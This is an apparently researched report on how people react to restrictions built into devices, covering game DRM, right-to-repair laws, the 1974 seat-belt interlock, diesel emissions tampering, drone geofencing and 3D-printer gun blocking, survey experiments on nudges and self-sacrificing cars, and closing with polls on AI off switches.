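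Denuvo is software that protects PC games from copying, and many players complain that it slows their games down. William Volckmann studied 86 Denuvo-protected games released between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. Pirates cracked some within days and others much later or never. Volckmann found that a game's price, genre and popularity did not predict how quickly pirates cracked it, so the timing was close to random and the games cracked early could be compared fairly with the rest.

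TechSpot reported that a game lost about 20% of its total revenue when pirates cracked it soon after release. If the protection held for 12 weeks, later piracy cost the publisher almost nothing, because most sales had already happened. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* quotes Volckmann's conclusion that there was "little justification to employ Denuvo long-term". Several large publishers already remove Denuvo some months after launch.

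Every game in Volckmann's sample launched with Denuvo, so the comparison shows what publishers gain when the protection holds, but not how many customers refuse to buy a protected game. Zike Cao's research, summarised by the Rotterdam School of Management, comes a little closer to measuring dislike. Games with Denuvo got significantly lower user ratings on the review site Metacritic. But some of the angry reviewers may be people who had hoped to play for free, as the paper's title, *Revenge after 'Freebies' Are Gone?*, suggests.

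The two sets of results are compatible. Record companies were selling the same songs on unprotected CDs, so DRM on downloads did little to stop piracy, and the restrictions it placed on buyers were mostly pointless. Denuvo often goes uncracked for the few weeks when protection matters most. Neither study found customers leaving in large numbers because of a lock.

### The right to repair

Votes are better evidence of what people want than sales are, and right-to-repair measures have won easily when put to voters. In 2020 about 75% of Massachusetts voters backed a measure giving car owners and independent garages access to the repair data that cars transmit wirelessly. Carmakers had funded an expensive campaign against it, with advertisements suggesting that stalkers could exploit the data. In 2023 about 84% of Maine voters approved a similar measure.

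By July 2026, 13 US states had passed some kind of repair law, according to Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026), and nine of those states covered consumer electronics. Eight of the nine laws were in force by late 2026, and Kansas's takes effect in July 2027. The advocacy group Fair Share estimated in *More than one-quarter of Americans covered by Right to Repair in 2026* that at least 35.5% of Americans would live in a state with a repair law in force by autumn 2026.

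Most of these laws require manufacturers to sell owners and independent shops the parts, tools and manuals that authorised repairers get. That doesn't help much if the device then rejects the part, so Oregon, Washington and Colorado also restrict parts pairing, as Manufacturing Dive reported. Oregon's law bars manufacturers from using pairing to block a working replacement part, reduce the device's performance, or show misleading warnings that the owner can't immediately dismiss, according to the Oregon Legislature's *SB 1596 A Staff Measure Summary*. It applies to equipment made after 1 January 2025. Washington's law has an exception for stand-alone biometric parts such as fingerprint readers, because a tampered-with replacement might give an intruder access.

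Google supported these bans. Apple strongly opposed them, but its practice has changed. When iFixit took apart an iPhone 16 Pro, it found that replacing the screen no longer disabled automatic brightness or True Tone.

Other states did not restrict these locks. Texas lets manufacturers require remote authorisation or an internet connection before a part will work, according to Tech Care Association's *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026), a guide from a trade group for repair shops. Texas and Kansas also let manufacturers offer a refund or a replacement device instead of repair materials. Colorado and Oregon exempt game consoles, whose makers have long argued that opening them up for repair would help pirates.

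Right-to-repair laws have rarely been enforced. In most states only the attorney general can sue, and Oregon's cannot sue over violations before July 2027. *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under 'Right To Repair' Law* (Bode, 2026) reported that no such law had been enforced in any state until a repair company sued three equipment makers in Colorado in the summer of 2026. Federal copyright law also hinders repair. The US Copyright Office periodically grants exemptions that let owners break a software lock to repair a device, and it plans to recommend renewing the one for consumer devices. But the exemptions don't make it legal to sell the tools for breaking those locks.

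Farmers have won the most. In July 2026 the FTC announced a ten-year settlement that requires Deere to give farmers and independent mechanics the same repair tools its dealers have, including those for pairing new electronic parts. Deere must release the remaining functions by 31 December 2026 and consider farmers' ability to pay when setting prices, according to the *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026). In April it had agreed to pay $99 million to settle a separate class action, but that settlement still needs final court approval.

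Deere defended its restrictions partly on environmental grounds, because someone with the full repair program might tamper with a tractor's emissions controls. The FTC called this a pretext. It quoted a Deere dealer who described environmental compliance as "the magic bullet to kill Right to Repair Legislation", and pointed out that under federal environmental guidance, manufacturers were supposed to share emissions repair tools with owners. Protecting the environment could have justified a narrow lock on the emissions controls, but not making farmers use a dealer to replace a sensor.

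### Why do so many people use locked devices anyway?

In 2003 the law professor Jonathan Zittrain predicted in MIT Technology Review that closed, appliance-like devices would replace the general-purpose PC, giving users more reliability but less control. That was a good forecast. Apple said in 2021 that more than a billion iPhones were in use, and outside the European Union nearly all of them get their apps only through Apple's store. Nintendo has sold more than 150 million Switch consoles, which run only software that Nintendo has approved. Netflix had more than 300 million subscribers at the end of 2024. The success of these products would be hard to explain if people simply rejected restrictions that serve someone else.

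Streaming is the easiest case to explain. Subscribers haven't bought the film, so they don't feel they are losing control of their own property, and they get a huge catalogue for a monthly fee. Music listeners chose streaming even though they could buy unprotected files. The last major record companies gave up DRM on downloads in 2009, but listeners have since largely stopped buying downloads. In 2024, streaming brought in 84% of American recorded-music revenue, and streaming services encrypt the songs that subscribers save to their phones.

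Many owners also rarely run into the restriction. Steve Jobs, then head of Apple, wrote in February 2007 that Apple had sold an average of 22 protected songs for each iPod, and that iPods typically held about 1,000 songs, so under 3% of the music on an average iPod had DRM. Jobs was answering complaints that iTunes trapped its customers, so he had a reason to play down the problem, but the low share may help explain why so few of them were angry.

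Microsoft's launch of the Xbox One shows most clearly how owners react when they do notice a restriction. In June 2013 Microsoft announced that the console would have to contact its servers at least once every 24 hours to play games, and that publishers would decide whether people could resell their discs. Players were furious, and Sony promised that its PlayStation 4 would have neither rule. Microsoft dropped both within two weeks. The two consoles still ran only approved software, as their predecessors had, but hardly anyone objected. Players had always lent discs and played offline, whereas few had ever wanted to write their own software for an Xbox.

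Price also affects whether people accept restrictions. Console makers often sell the machine at little or no profit and earn their money on games, and many printer makers do the same with ink. Lexmark sold toner cartridges either at full price or at about 20% off, with a chip on the discounted ones that prevented anyone from refilling them. Customers who chose the discount accepted a restriction that served Lexmark in exchange for a lower price. Most buyers of cheap printers don't get such a clear choice, and may not think about the price of ink until the first cartridge runs out.

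Apple's control over apps also gives owners some protection, since its reviewers keep out a good deal of malware and fraud. But the same control lets Apple charge developers commission and exclude rival stores, so it is a mixed case, like Apple's limits on rival wallets. Since March 2024, EU law has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones there. Low use of those stores wouldn't prove that owners are content, because Apple has attached fees and warnings to them.

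Some people also buy a locked product because they have few alternatives. Farmers kept buying Deere's machines throughout the dispute. According to the FTC, this was because Deere dominated the market, a replacement machine costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a farm with several Deere machines would have trouble making another brand work with them. Farmers also couldn't tell in advance what the lock would cost them. Only 185 (6%) of the 2,958 fault codes that only a dealer could resolve came with a message to contact one. Deere's sales before the lawsuit are therefore poor evidence that its customers were satisfied.

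The number of people using a locked device is therefore weak evidence of whether they approve of the lock. The claim that people reject restrictions serving others is true only in a narrower form. They tolerate many such restrictions if the product is cheap or convenient and the lock was there from the start, but they object when it interferes with something they already do, especially if the rule changes after the sale. Who benefits matters then, because owners want to know what the lock is for, and it is hard to defend a lock that exists so that the manufacturer's dealers can sell them the part.

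There don't need to be many objectors, either. Most Americans have never repaired a tractor, but the farmers who do lost enough money that they spent years lobbying state legislatures, and Colorado passed a repair law for farm equipment in 2023.

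## What happened when machines enforced safety rules on their owners?

Owners have often disabled machines that enforced safety rules on them, even when the rule was for their own protection. The best-documented case is the seat-belt interlock, which kept American cars of the 1974 model year from starting until the people in front had put on their belts. It roughly doubled belt use, but many drivers hated it and disconnected it. After 14 months, Congress took away the regulator's power to require it.

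The interlock benefited the driver most, but it also blocked the driver, and the government set the rule, so it doesn't fit neatly into either kind of restriction.

### How the interlock worked

Few Americans wore seat belts in the early 1970s. In cars older than the 1972 model year, about one person in five used the lap belt and one in twenty used the shoulder belt, according to *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975), a survey for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

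NHTSA preferred air bags, which protect people without their help. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) reports that from January 1972 carmakers could choose between automatic protection and a warning light with a buzzer, and nearly all chose the buzzer. Drivers silenced it by leaving the belt buckled behind them or by tying a knot in it so it couldn't retract. When air bags fell behind schedule, NHTSA required the interlock as a stopgap on all cars made from 15 August 1973.

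The interlock defeated the old tricks by checking the order of events. After a sensor detected that someone had sat down, a circuit kept the starter motor from running until that person latched the belt or pulled it out more than four inches. A belt fastened before the driver sat down didn't count. The same cars had a new belt, with the shoulder strap permanently joined to the lap strap, so comparisons with older cars measure the effect of both changes.

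Carmakers had only about six months' notice, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. They fitted a bypass button for starting the car if the interlock failed, but the button sometimes failed too. The passenger seat sensor could mistake a bag of groceries for an unbelted person.

### One small trial beforehand

The Transportation Research Board found only one NHTSA-funded study that had compared the interlock with milder systems before the mandate. In *Effectiveness of Safety Belt Warning and Interlock Systems*, Cohen and Brown (1973) reported on four systems tried one after another in rental cars in Fayetteville, North Carolina, between September 1972 and January 1973. A counter in each car's boot recorded how often the engine started and how often someone pulled out the belt.

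Drivers used belts on 23% of trips with no warning system, 51% with the ordinary buzzer, 49% with a buzzer that checked the order of events, and 56% with the interlock. The last three figures did not differ significantly in statistical terms, so the trial gave little reason to think that blocking the engine would achieve much more than a buzzer. The new belt made a clear difference to shoulder strap use. About 80% of the interlock drivers said they wore the strap on most trips, compared with 65% of those with the same belt and no interlock, and fewer than 10% of those with the old detachable strap.

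A third of the interlock drivers said they would disconnect the system if it came with their own car, and another 19% said they would modify it. Fewer than half would have used it as it was.

This was a thin basis for a national rule. Only 94 of the people interviewed had driven a car with an interlock, nearly all of them men and most of them on business trips. Interviewers had walked each renter to the car and explained the system, whereas Westefeld and Phillips later surveyed drivers of 1974 cars and found that 43% had received no instructions. NHTSA also had an encouraging result from 1971, when government employees wore their belts 95% of the time in cars with interlocks, but they were at work and driving their employer's cars.

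### What owners did with it

The interlock worked well at first. In 1975, Leon Robertson of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published observations from 138 sites in and around six cities. In 1974 cars, 59% of drivers wore a belt, compared with 28% in 1973 cars, which had only the buzzer.

Robertson's study found that 59% of drivers in 1974 cars wore belts, leaving 41% who did not. This seems to be the source of the common claim that 41% of drivers bypassed the interlock, and opponents of the rule were already misreading the figure that way at the time. Some of the unbelted drivers had certainly disabled the interlock, but others could have buckled up to start the car and then unbuckled, or pulled out the belt without latching it.

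Westefeld and Phillips measured bypassing directly by telephoning 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars. Of these drivers, 33% said that someone had disabled the interlock, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13% said they sometimes fooled it, for example by buckling the belt behind their backs, and 8% did so more than half the time. Disabling and frequent fooling add up to 41%, so the popular figure is about right, but only by coincidence, because it came from a study of something else.

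NHTSA's contractors also watched traffic in 19 cities. *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1976) reports that belt use over 1974 as a whole averaged about 67% in 1974 cars and 28% in 1973 cars. In the 1974 cars, the share of people in the front seats wearing at least a lap belt fell from 76% in February 1974 to 43% in June 1975, which was still about twice the rate in 1973 cars.

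More drivers disliked the interlock (59%) than liked it (36%). Even among those who usually wore both straps, 41% had an unfavourable opinion. Of the drivers, 23% had left the interlock working but said they wanted to disable it. Nearly all of this group hadn't got around to it, and only 2% of them mentioned that disabling it was against the law.

Drivers bypassed the interlock mostly for practical reasons. Inconvenience, discomfort and short trips were each mentioned by 11% or 12% of all drivers. Some wanted to warm up the engine or move the car in the driveway without buckling up. Only 5% of all drivers, or about one in nine of those who had bypassed it, objected on principle.

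### Repeal

Some drivers who resented the interlock wrote to Congress. In October 1974, Congress barred NHTSA from requiring either an interlock or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. The law also let owners and dealers remove existing interlocks.

Carmakers changed over gradually during the 1975 model year. Some cars had an interlock, some had the new brief warning, and some, sold for a short period, had a disconnected interlock but kept a light and buzzer that continued until the driver buckled up. Westefeld and Phillips interviewed owners of each kind of car in December 1975 and had already observed some of them in traffic.

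| System when the car was new | Said they usually wore a belt | Seen wearing a belt | Said someone had disabled the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous light and buzzer | 70% | 65% | 20% |
| Interlock | 50% | 50% | 36% |
| Light and buzzer for 4–8 seconds | 33% | 44% | 4% |
| No working system | 24% | 31% | – |

The continuous buzzer did better than the interlock, probably in part because fewer owners disabled it. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment. Only 326 of the drivers interviewed had bought cars with the continuous buzzer, and interlock owners had had their cars about a month longer. But the gap is large, so Congress had ruled out what may have been the most effective system along with the most disliked one.

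The replacement, a warning that lasted four to eight seconds, was nearly useless. The Transportation Research Board found no empirical basis for that duration. In a later test with rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1% of drivers with the new warning wore both straps, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no warning.

The interlock created little lasting habit of wearing seat belts. *Automobile Seat Belt Use After the Interlock* reported that in early 1976 about two-thirds of drivers in 1974–76 models wore no belt. Automotive Fleet's *Seat Belt Usage Down* (1977) reported that in NHTSA's next count, 29.2% of drivers in 1974 models wore belts, compared with 19.8% of drivers in new 1977 models.

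Belt use reached 75% by 2002, mainly because states passed laws requiring belts and police enforced them. In a 1978 survey, Americans had preferred automatic protection by two to one over anything that "forced" them to buckle up, whether an interlock or a fine. But a driver who risks a fine can still start the car, and most states brought in their laws over several years.

### Renters mostly left the interlock alone

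People who didn't own the car were less likely to disable the interlock. Westefeld and Phillips observed nearly 45,000 people returning 1974 rental cars to airports in Miami, Chicago and Los Angeles, and 82% had fastened their belts. Interviewers questioned thousands of renters who weren't wearing the shoulder strap properly. Only 1% of these renters had disconnected the interlock, and 16% had got around it without disconnecting it. Another 19% said it wasn't working when they picked up the car.

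Renters have little reason to hunt for a plug under the seat of a car they will return in a few days, and they may worry about damaging someone else's property. But the difference between renters and owners is smaller than it looks, because most of the airport observations were made when the cars were fairly new. In February 1974, belt use in 1974 cars in general was 76%, only a little below the renters' rate. The share of owners with a disabled interlock rose over time, from 30% among those who had owned their car for up to six months to 40% after 15 to 18 months.

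The Fayetteville renters' comments about their own cars therefore predicted owners' behavior better than how they used the rented ones. A test on people who use a device briefly or at work will probably underestimate how many owners would disable it.

### The insurers' later trial

In 2012 Congress relaxed the ban by letting NHTSA accept interlocks as one way to meet a safety standard. General Motors then offered one that kept the car in "park" until the driver and front passenger buckled up. According to Automotive Fleet, the company sold it only as an option on 2015 fleet vehicles. Most buyers were therefore employers and other organisations, which would own the cars but not have to drive them.

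IIHS recruited 32 Maryland drivers who had recently been fined for not wearing a seat belt (*Status Report*, 2017). The drivers thought they were test-driving a Chevrolet. Half of them got a car with the interlock, and their belt use rose by 16% compared with an ordinary intermittent chime. The Day reported that six of these 16 drivers found ways around the interlock.

IIHS's *Belt reminders can be just as effective as interlocks* (2019) reported a follow-up study in which a 100-second chime, a nonstop chime, and an interlock that limited the car to 15 miles per hour each raised belt use by 30–34% over the intermittent chime. David Kidd, who led the study, explained that a persistent reminder is enough for the many people who simply forget their belts, while those who really dislike belts find ways around an interlock. The samples were small, but the result matches what Westefeld and Phillips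 found among owners of 1975 cars.

Attitudes had softened too. In *Consumer acceptance of enhanced seat belt reminders*, Kidd and Singer (2019) asked drivers about three reminders and three interlocks after a short drive with each. The drivers found interlocks no less acceptable than reminders. But by then about 90% of Americans in front seats wore belts, so an interlock would rarely have stopped them. The drives were also too short to reveal many faults. In the longer road trial, two drivers said the speed limiter had suddenly slowed the car because it registered groceries or other objects as a passenger, much as the sensors had in 1974. Two others thought a sudden slowdown had nearly caused a crash.

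### Diesel owners removed pollution controls

Pollution controls on diesel engines mainly protect other people, while the owner pays to maintain them. A filter traps soot, and a catalyst breaks down nitrogen oxides using a fluid that the owner has to top up. If the fluid runs out or a sensor reports a fault, the engine's software cuts its power, in some cases limiting the vehicle to about five miles per hour. This kind of interlock can strand a truck because of a broken sensor.

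Many owners have the whole system taken out. A mechanic removes the filter and catalyst and loads new software so the engine runs without them. In 2020, enforcement staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated from sellers' records that more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks had been modified this way over about a decade, or about 15% of those built with the controls. They calculated that the extra pollution equaled that of more than 9 million additional trucks with working controls.

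That is lower than the 33% who had disabled the seat-belt interlock, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Removing emissions controls takes money and a specialist, whereas a driver could unplug the interlock by hand. Truck owners also had more to gain, since removal can save fuel and avoid repairs costing thousands of dollars.

The US government has since eased the restriction without making removal legal. In August 2025 the EPA urged manufacturers to reprogram existing vehicles so that they slow down later and less sharply. It also said that new diesel trucks from the 2027 model year must not lose power suddenly when the fluid runs out. In January 2026 the Justice Department said it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' diagnostic systems, though it could still seek civil penalties.

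### Speed warnings and drunk-driving detection

Intelligent speed assistance is a much gentler restriction. The car works out the speed limit from a camera, a digital map or both, and reacts when the driver exceeds it. Manufacturers can choose a sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, or an automatic cut in power. The driver can always override the system by pressing harder on the pedal, and can also switch it off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts. The European Union required it in new car models from July 2022 and in every new car from July 2024.

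When the system misreads a sign, it annoys drivers by warning them even though they are obeying the law. The EU's technical rules require the car to identify the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance in a road test, so a system that passes can still make many errors on a long drive. Some carmakers have made the system easier to silence. Renault, for example, fits a button that takes a couple of presses to restore the driver's preferred settings, including no speed warning.

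Letting drivers override a speed limiter keeps opposition down, but it also reduces the safety benefit. Frank Lai and Oliver Carsten of the University of Leeds studied British drivers whose cars had this kind of limiter. They found that the drivers who stood to benefit most from it tended to override it most.

American plans for drunk drivers are stricter. A November 2021 law requires NHTSA to mandate technology in new cars that passively detects an impaired driver and then prevents or limits driving. The technology could, for example, measure alcohol in the driver's breath or through the skin, or monitor the driver's eyes or steering. Drunk-driving crashes killed about 12,400 people in the United States in 2023. NHTSA was supposed to issue the rule by November 2024, but by January 2026 it had only asked for comments on how such a rule might work, so new cars do not have to include the technology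 yet.

Opponents call it a "kill switch" and warn that governments could use it to shut cars down, although the law doesn't provide for remote control. In November 2023 the House of Representatives voted 229 to 201 against an amendment by Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, to defund the mandate. A second attempt in January 2026 failed by a wider margin, 268 to 164. Opponents have also introduced bills to repeal the mandate.

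Unlike the interlock's critics, these opponents have no experience with the device, so they object to who might control it and what would happen if it made a mistake. The worry about mistakes is reasonable. Americans make hundreds of millions of car trips a day, so a detector that wrongly stopped one sober driver in every 1,000 trips would do so hundreds of thousands of times a day. Those drivers would have no way to fix the problem, whereas drivers stopped by the seat-belt interlock could usually buckle up and go.

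### Drones and 3D printers

DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, began blocking its drones from flying near airports in 2013 and later added places such as prisons and power stations. US law banned many of these flights but didn't require drones to prevent them. Police, firefighters and commercial pilots who had permission to fly in these areas still had to apply to DJI to unlock their drones.

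In January 2025 DJI replaced the block in the United States with a warning that pilots can dismiss. It argued that pilots should be responsible for obeying the law, and that the authorities could now identify drones by a radio signal that regulators had made compulsory. Critics thought the timing was poor because, four days before the announcement, a drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and put it out of service for several days. The old block was still in place then, so geofencing, as such blocks are known, hadn't stopped every dangerous flight.

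DJI had introduced the restriction voluntarily, so it could drop it without public debate. Legislators in New York and California have instead sought to require restrictions by law on 3D printers, which can make parts for untraceable guns. New York's rule came first, as part of the state budget, and Everytown for Gun Safety (2026) celebrated it as the first of its kind. According to Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, software would compare each design with a database of known gun parts, and the printer would not make anything too similar.

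Many gun parts look like ordinary parts. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, gives the example of a model hand drill shaped rather like a pistol. Software strict enough to catch every gun would also block some drills. Udinmwen (2026), in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, raises the same concern about machine parts. Lieb (2026), in *‘It’s not going to work’*, reports similar doubts about New York's law.

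For decades, many colour photocopiers have been built not to copy banknotes, and hardly anyone minds. Few people have a lawful reason to copy money, and copiers can easily tell it from other documents because central banks print a machine-readable pattern of small circles on the notes. Gun designers have no reason to add such a mark to their designs.

Neither state's requirement has taken effect in practice. New York's law, signed on 27 May 2026, gave officials 90 days to convene a working group and set a loose timetable for later steps, according to *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility*, from the 3D-printing news site Fabbaloo. Fabbaloo warned that some brands might leave New York and that printers built from open-source designs might become unusable there.

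California's bill passed the Senate by 30 votes to 10 and the Assembly by 60 to 18, Stevenson reported. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026) listed it among the gun bills on 26 September. But Morales (2026), in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*, points out that existing printers are exempt and that the requirement depends on a technical standard that ASTM, an industry standards body, hasn't written. Stevenson thought the outcome seemed to satisfy all parties, though that may change if ASTM writes the standard and printers start blocking print jobs.

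### What drove the reaction besides who benefits?

Public acceptance seems to depend most on how often a device interrupts lawful activity. The seat-belt interlock applied every time someone started the car, even to move it a few feet. Westefeld and Phillips found disabled interlocks in the cars of 28% of people who drove under 10,000 miles a year and 43% of those who drove 20,000 or more. High-mileage drivers' interlocks may also have malfunctioned more often, so this isn't proof. But the reasons drivers gave for disabling them also support this explanation, as does the public's indifference to copiers that reject banknotes.

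False alarms added to the interlock's problems but probably weren't the main one. In all, 19% of drivers reported a fault, and 9% had a car that wouldn't start even with the belt fastened. Far more than 19% bypassed the interlock, and most of those who did blamed the belt or the inconvenience. Errors could matter more for drunk-driving detectors and 3D printers, because an owner who is wrongly blocked can't fix the error by complying.

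It is harder to tell how much a hurried introduction matters. The Transportation Research Board blamed the interlock's failure partly on its rapid introduction and poor testing, at a time when most people didn't wear belts and weren't convinced that they helped. The milder reactions in 2019 fit that explanation but can't confirm it, because the law, the comfort of belts and much else had changed by then. Time alone doesn't bring acceptance, since diesel owners kept removing pollution controls for a decade or more after the controls became standard.

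The evidence on overrides is stronger. Drivers in both the 1970s and the 2010s were at least as likely to wear belts with a persistent reminder as with an interlock, and fewer owners of 1975 cars disabled the reminder. A driver in a hurry could put up with the noise for one trip, but had to disable an interlock to get past it and then had no reason to reconnect it. The override has to inconvenience the driver each time, because the four-to-eight-second buzzer was easy to ignore and barely changed behaviour. The 2021 drunk-driving law doesn't mention an override, so NHTSA would have to decide whether a driver could overrule the car in an emergency.

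## What do surveys and experiments show about who benefits and what people accept?

In surveys, people prefer restrictions that benefit themselves to ones that benefit society, and the preference is stronger when they have more to lose. It was weak for mild policies such as automatic pension saving, and strong for a self-driving car that might sacrifice its passengers. Nobody seems to have published a poll or experiment about an AI chip that would refuse its owner's instructions. Pollsters asked about AI "off switches" and chip exports in 2026, but most respondents will never own such a chip.

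### Self-driving cars that might sacrifice their passengers

Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan surveyed people about a self-driving car that can save pedestrians only by killing its own passenger, an extreme case of a machine that puts other people ahead of its owner. Their 2016 paper, reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, reports six online surveys run between June and November 2015. The 1,928 participants were US residents who were paid 25 cents each through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

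| Study | Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill 10 pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | The same, with between 1 and 100 pedestrians | 23% approved of the sacrifice to save one pedestrian; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely would you be to buy each kind of car, from 1 to 100? | Median of 50 for a car that protects its passengers and 19 for one that minimises deaths, with a family member on board |
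| 4 | 267 | Divide 100 points among ways of programming the car | The self-sacrificing program got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for one's own |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce the sacrifice, from 0 to 100? | The average was below 50 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely would you be to buy a self-driving car with and without a government rule that it must minimise deaths? | Median of 21 with the rule and 59 without it |

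The participants approved of the car that would sacrifice its passengers and wanted other people to have it, but were much less keen to buy one themselves. Their moral judgment stayed the same when they imagined themselves inside, and they rated the sacrifice as more moral than not even with a family member in the car.

This is a social dilemma, in which everyone gains if all follow a rule but each person does better by leaving it to the others. The usual solution is a law that binds everyone, but the participants opposed that too. They were somewhat more willing to require the sacrifice when an algorithm was driving than when a human was, but support was still low. The researchers warned that a mandate might lead to more deaths overall if it discouraged people from buying cars that were safer in general.

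The two cars in study 3 differed only in whom they protected, so the gap between 50 and 19 is unusually direct evidence that people care whom a machine serves. Rahwan's statement in MIT News' *Driverless cars* that "everybody wants their own car to protect them at all costs" is a bit too strong, since participants were lukewarm even about the protective car.

Study 6 is harder to interpret because the unregulated car could have had any programming. The gap between 59 and 21 therefore reflects both dislike of the self-sacrificing program and dislike of the government requiring it.

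These surveys are also a limited guide to opinions about AI chips because the stakes differ. The owner of a chip that refused a dangerous task would lose time or money rather than a child, so the gap would probably be smaller. The participants weren't a representative sample, and the researchers cautioned that opinions on such a new subject might not last.

### Policies that steer people for their own good or society's

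A nudge steers people towards an option without taking the others away, for example by making it the default. *Public Views on Policies Involving Nudges* (Hagman et al., 2015) asked 952 people in Sweden and the United States to judge descriptions of such policies. Some policies were meant to benefit the person being nudged, such as putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. Others were meant to benefit society, such as registering everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out.

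Most people in Sweden and the United States accepted the nudges, and Swedes did so slightly more often than Americans. Nudges for a person's own good were more popular than nudges for society's good. A majority also thought the nudges intruded on their freedom of choice, so people can accept a policy they find intrusive.

Swedish psychologists later asked 629 adults how acceptable they found eight of these nudges. They then preregistered a repeat of the survey, publishing their predictions and methods before collecting data from 607 more adults. On a scale from 1 to 4, acceptability averaged 3.15 for the personal nudges and 3.02 for the social ones in the first survey, and 3.09 and 3.02 in the second. As expected, the personal nudges scored higher both times, but the difference was very small.

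One reason may be that the two groups of nudges weren't very different. Participants thought the personal nudges did society as much good as the social ones, presumably because healthier people cost taxpayers less. The difference was that the social nudges did less for the individual.

The psychologists therefore also looked at how each participant's own view of a nudge related to accepting it. They estimated how strongly three ratings predicted acceptance, on a standardised scale where numbers further from zero mean a stronger link. The preregistered survey gave these results:

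| Participant's rating of the nudge | Personal nudges | Social nudges |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits individuals | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Benefits society | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Restricts freedom of choice | −0.11 | −0.18 |

People supported a nudge less when they saw it as intrusive, but support was much more strongly linked to seeing it as useful. Even for the social nudges, benefits to individuals mattered as much as benefits to society. These are correlations, and people who already like a policy may rate it as both useful and harmless.

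Intrusiveness mattered more when people saw little personal benefit in a policy. The second survey added a nudge in which a shop asks customers to round up their bill and give the difference to charity. Only about 45% found this acceptable, and about 60% thought it restricted freedom, although customers could say no. The link between seeing the nudge as restrictive and rejecting it was stronger than for the other eight nudges.

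The psychologists examined which moral intuitions were linked to opposition to nudges. People who cared more about preventing harm and treating others fairly tended to accept nudges. Those who put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity saw nudges as more restrictive but were no less likely to accept them. Dislike of government interference in people's lives predicted opposition most consistently, while a general belief that people should be free to do as they want made little difference. Only about 9% of the second sample clearly opposed the nudges, and they were strongly individualist.

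A separate pair of Swedish experiments tested whether people are more willing to accept a nudge when the alternative is a law, as the researchers expected. The researchers told some participants that the alternative was a law, told others that it was to do nothing, and gave the rest no alternative. In the first experiment, with 608 people, the threat of a law made no difference to acceptance. In the second, which 962 people completed, acceptance was lower when the alternative was a law, averaging 3.3 on a scale from −12 to 12, compared with 4.6 when the alternative was to do nothing.

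People may have disliked the nudge because they disliked the law, or some may have wanted the law instead. Many participants also couldn't say afterwards which alternative they had read about. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that people will welcome a voluntary restriction just because a compulsory one would be worse.

### How people react to losing a freedom

In 1966, the American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of psychological reactance, which holds that people who lose a freedom, or fear losing it, want it back and find the forbidden option more attractive. The theory applies only to freedoms people expected to have. That fits the Xbox One, where players objected only to the new restrictions.

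In an early experiment, Brehm and colleagues asked students to rate some records and promised they could choose one to keep. Some students then learned that their third favourite was no longer available, and they rated it more highly than before. Michael Mazis and colleagues found a similar effect after the Miami area banned phosphate detergents in the early 1970s. Shoppers there had a higher opinion of how well the detergents worked than shoppers in Tampa, where they were still on sale.

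People don't always resist restrictions. Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons (2012) told participants about a plan to lower city speed limits for safety. Participants who read that the change was certain viewed it more favourably than a comparison group did, apparently because they were reconciling themselves to it. Those who read that it might still fail viewed it less favourably. This suggests that owners would object less to a restriction they regard as settled than to one they think they can still stop. But a legal requirement isn't enough if owners can get around it, since drivers resented and unplugged the seat-belt interlock even though it was compulsory.

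Reactance, the urge to resist a loss of freedom, may explain better than who benefits why people accept disk encryption more readily than copy protection. Owners lose no freedom to a lock they can remove, so they have nothing to react against, whoever benefits. The theory also predicts that owners will resist rules meant for their own good. To separate the two explanations, researchers could describe the same device to everyone and vary only who gains from it and who can change its rules. Nobody seems to have done this for AI hardware.

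### Polls on AI off switches and chips

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a US non-profit that studies AI policy, asked 1,007 likely voters whether the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Of these, 86% agreed and 6% disagreed (*AI Toplines*, 2026).

The question didn't specify how the switch would work or who would control it. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) acknowledges the missing mechanism and lists possibilities from chip controls to cutting a data centre's power. The question also included no argument against the idea. When the same poll asked about government safety testing and included critics' objections, 59% supported it and 23% opposed it. Testing is a different policy, so the wording can't account for the whole gap, but 86% is probably close to the most support an off switch could get.

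Two other sources cover switches controlled by whoever runs the AI. FLI's *AI Principles* (2026) is a February poll of 1,004 likely voters, conducted for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. In the poll, 69% strongly agreed and 14% somewhat agreed that "human operators" must be able to shut powerful systems down promptly. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that tested arguments for AI safety rules in July and August. Whether or not they worried about AI catastrophes, participants supported six measures, including a requirement that companies have a "kill switch" for a crisis.

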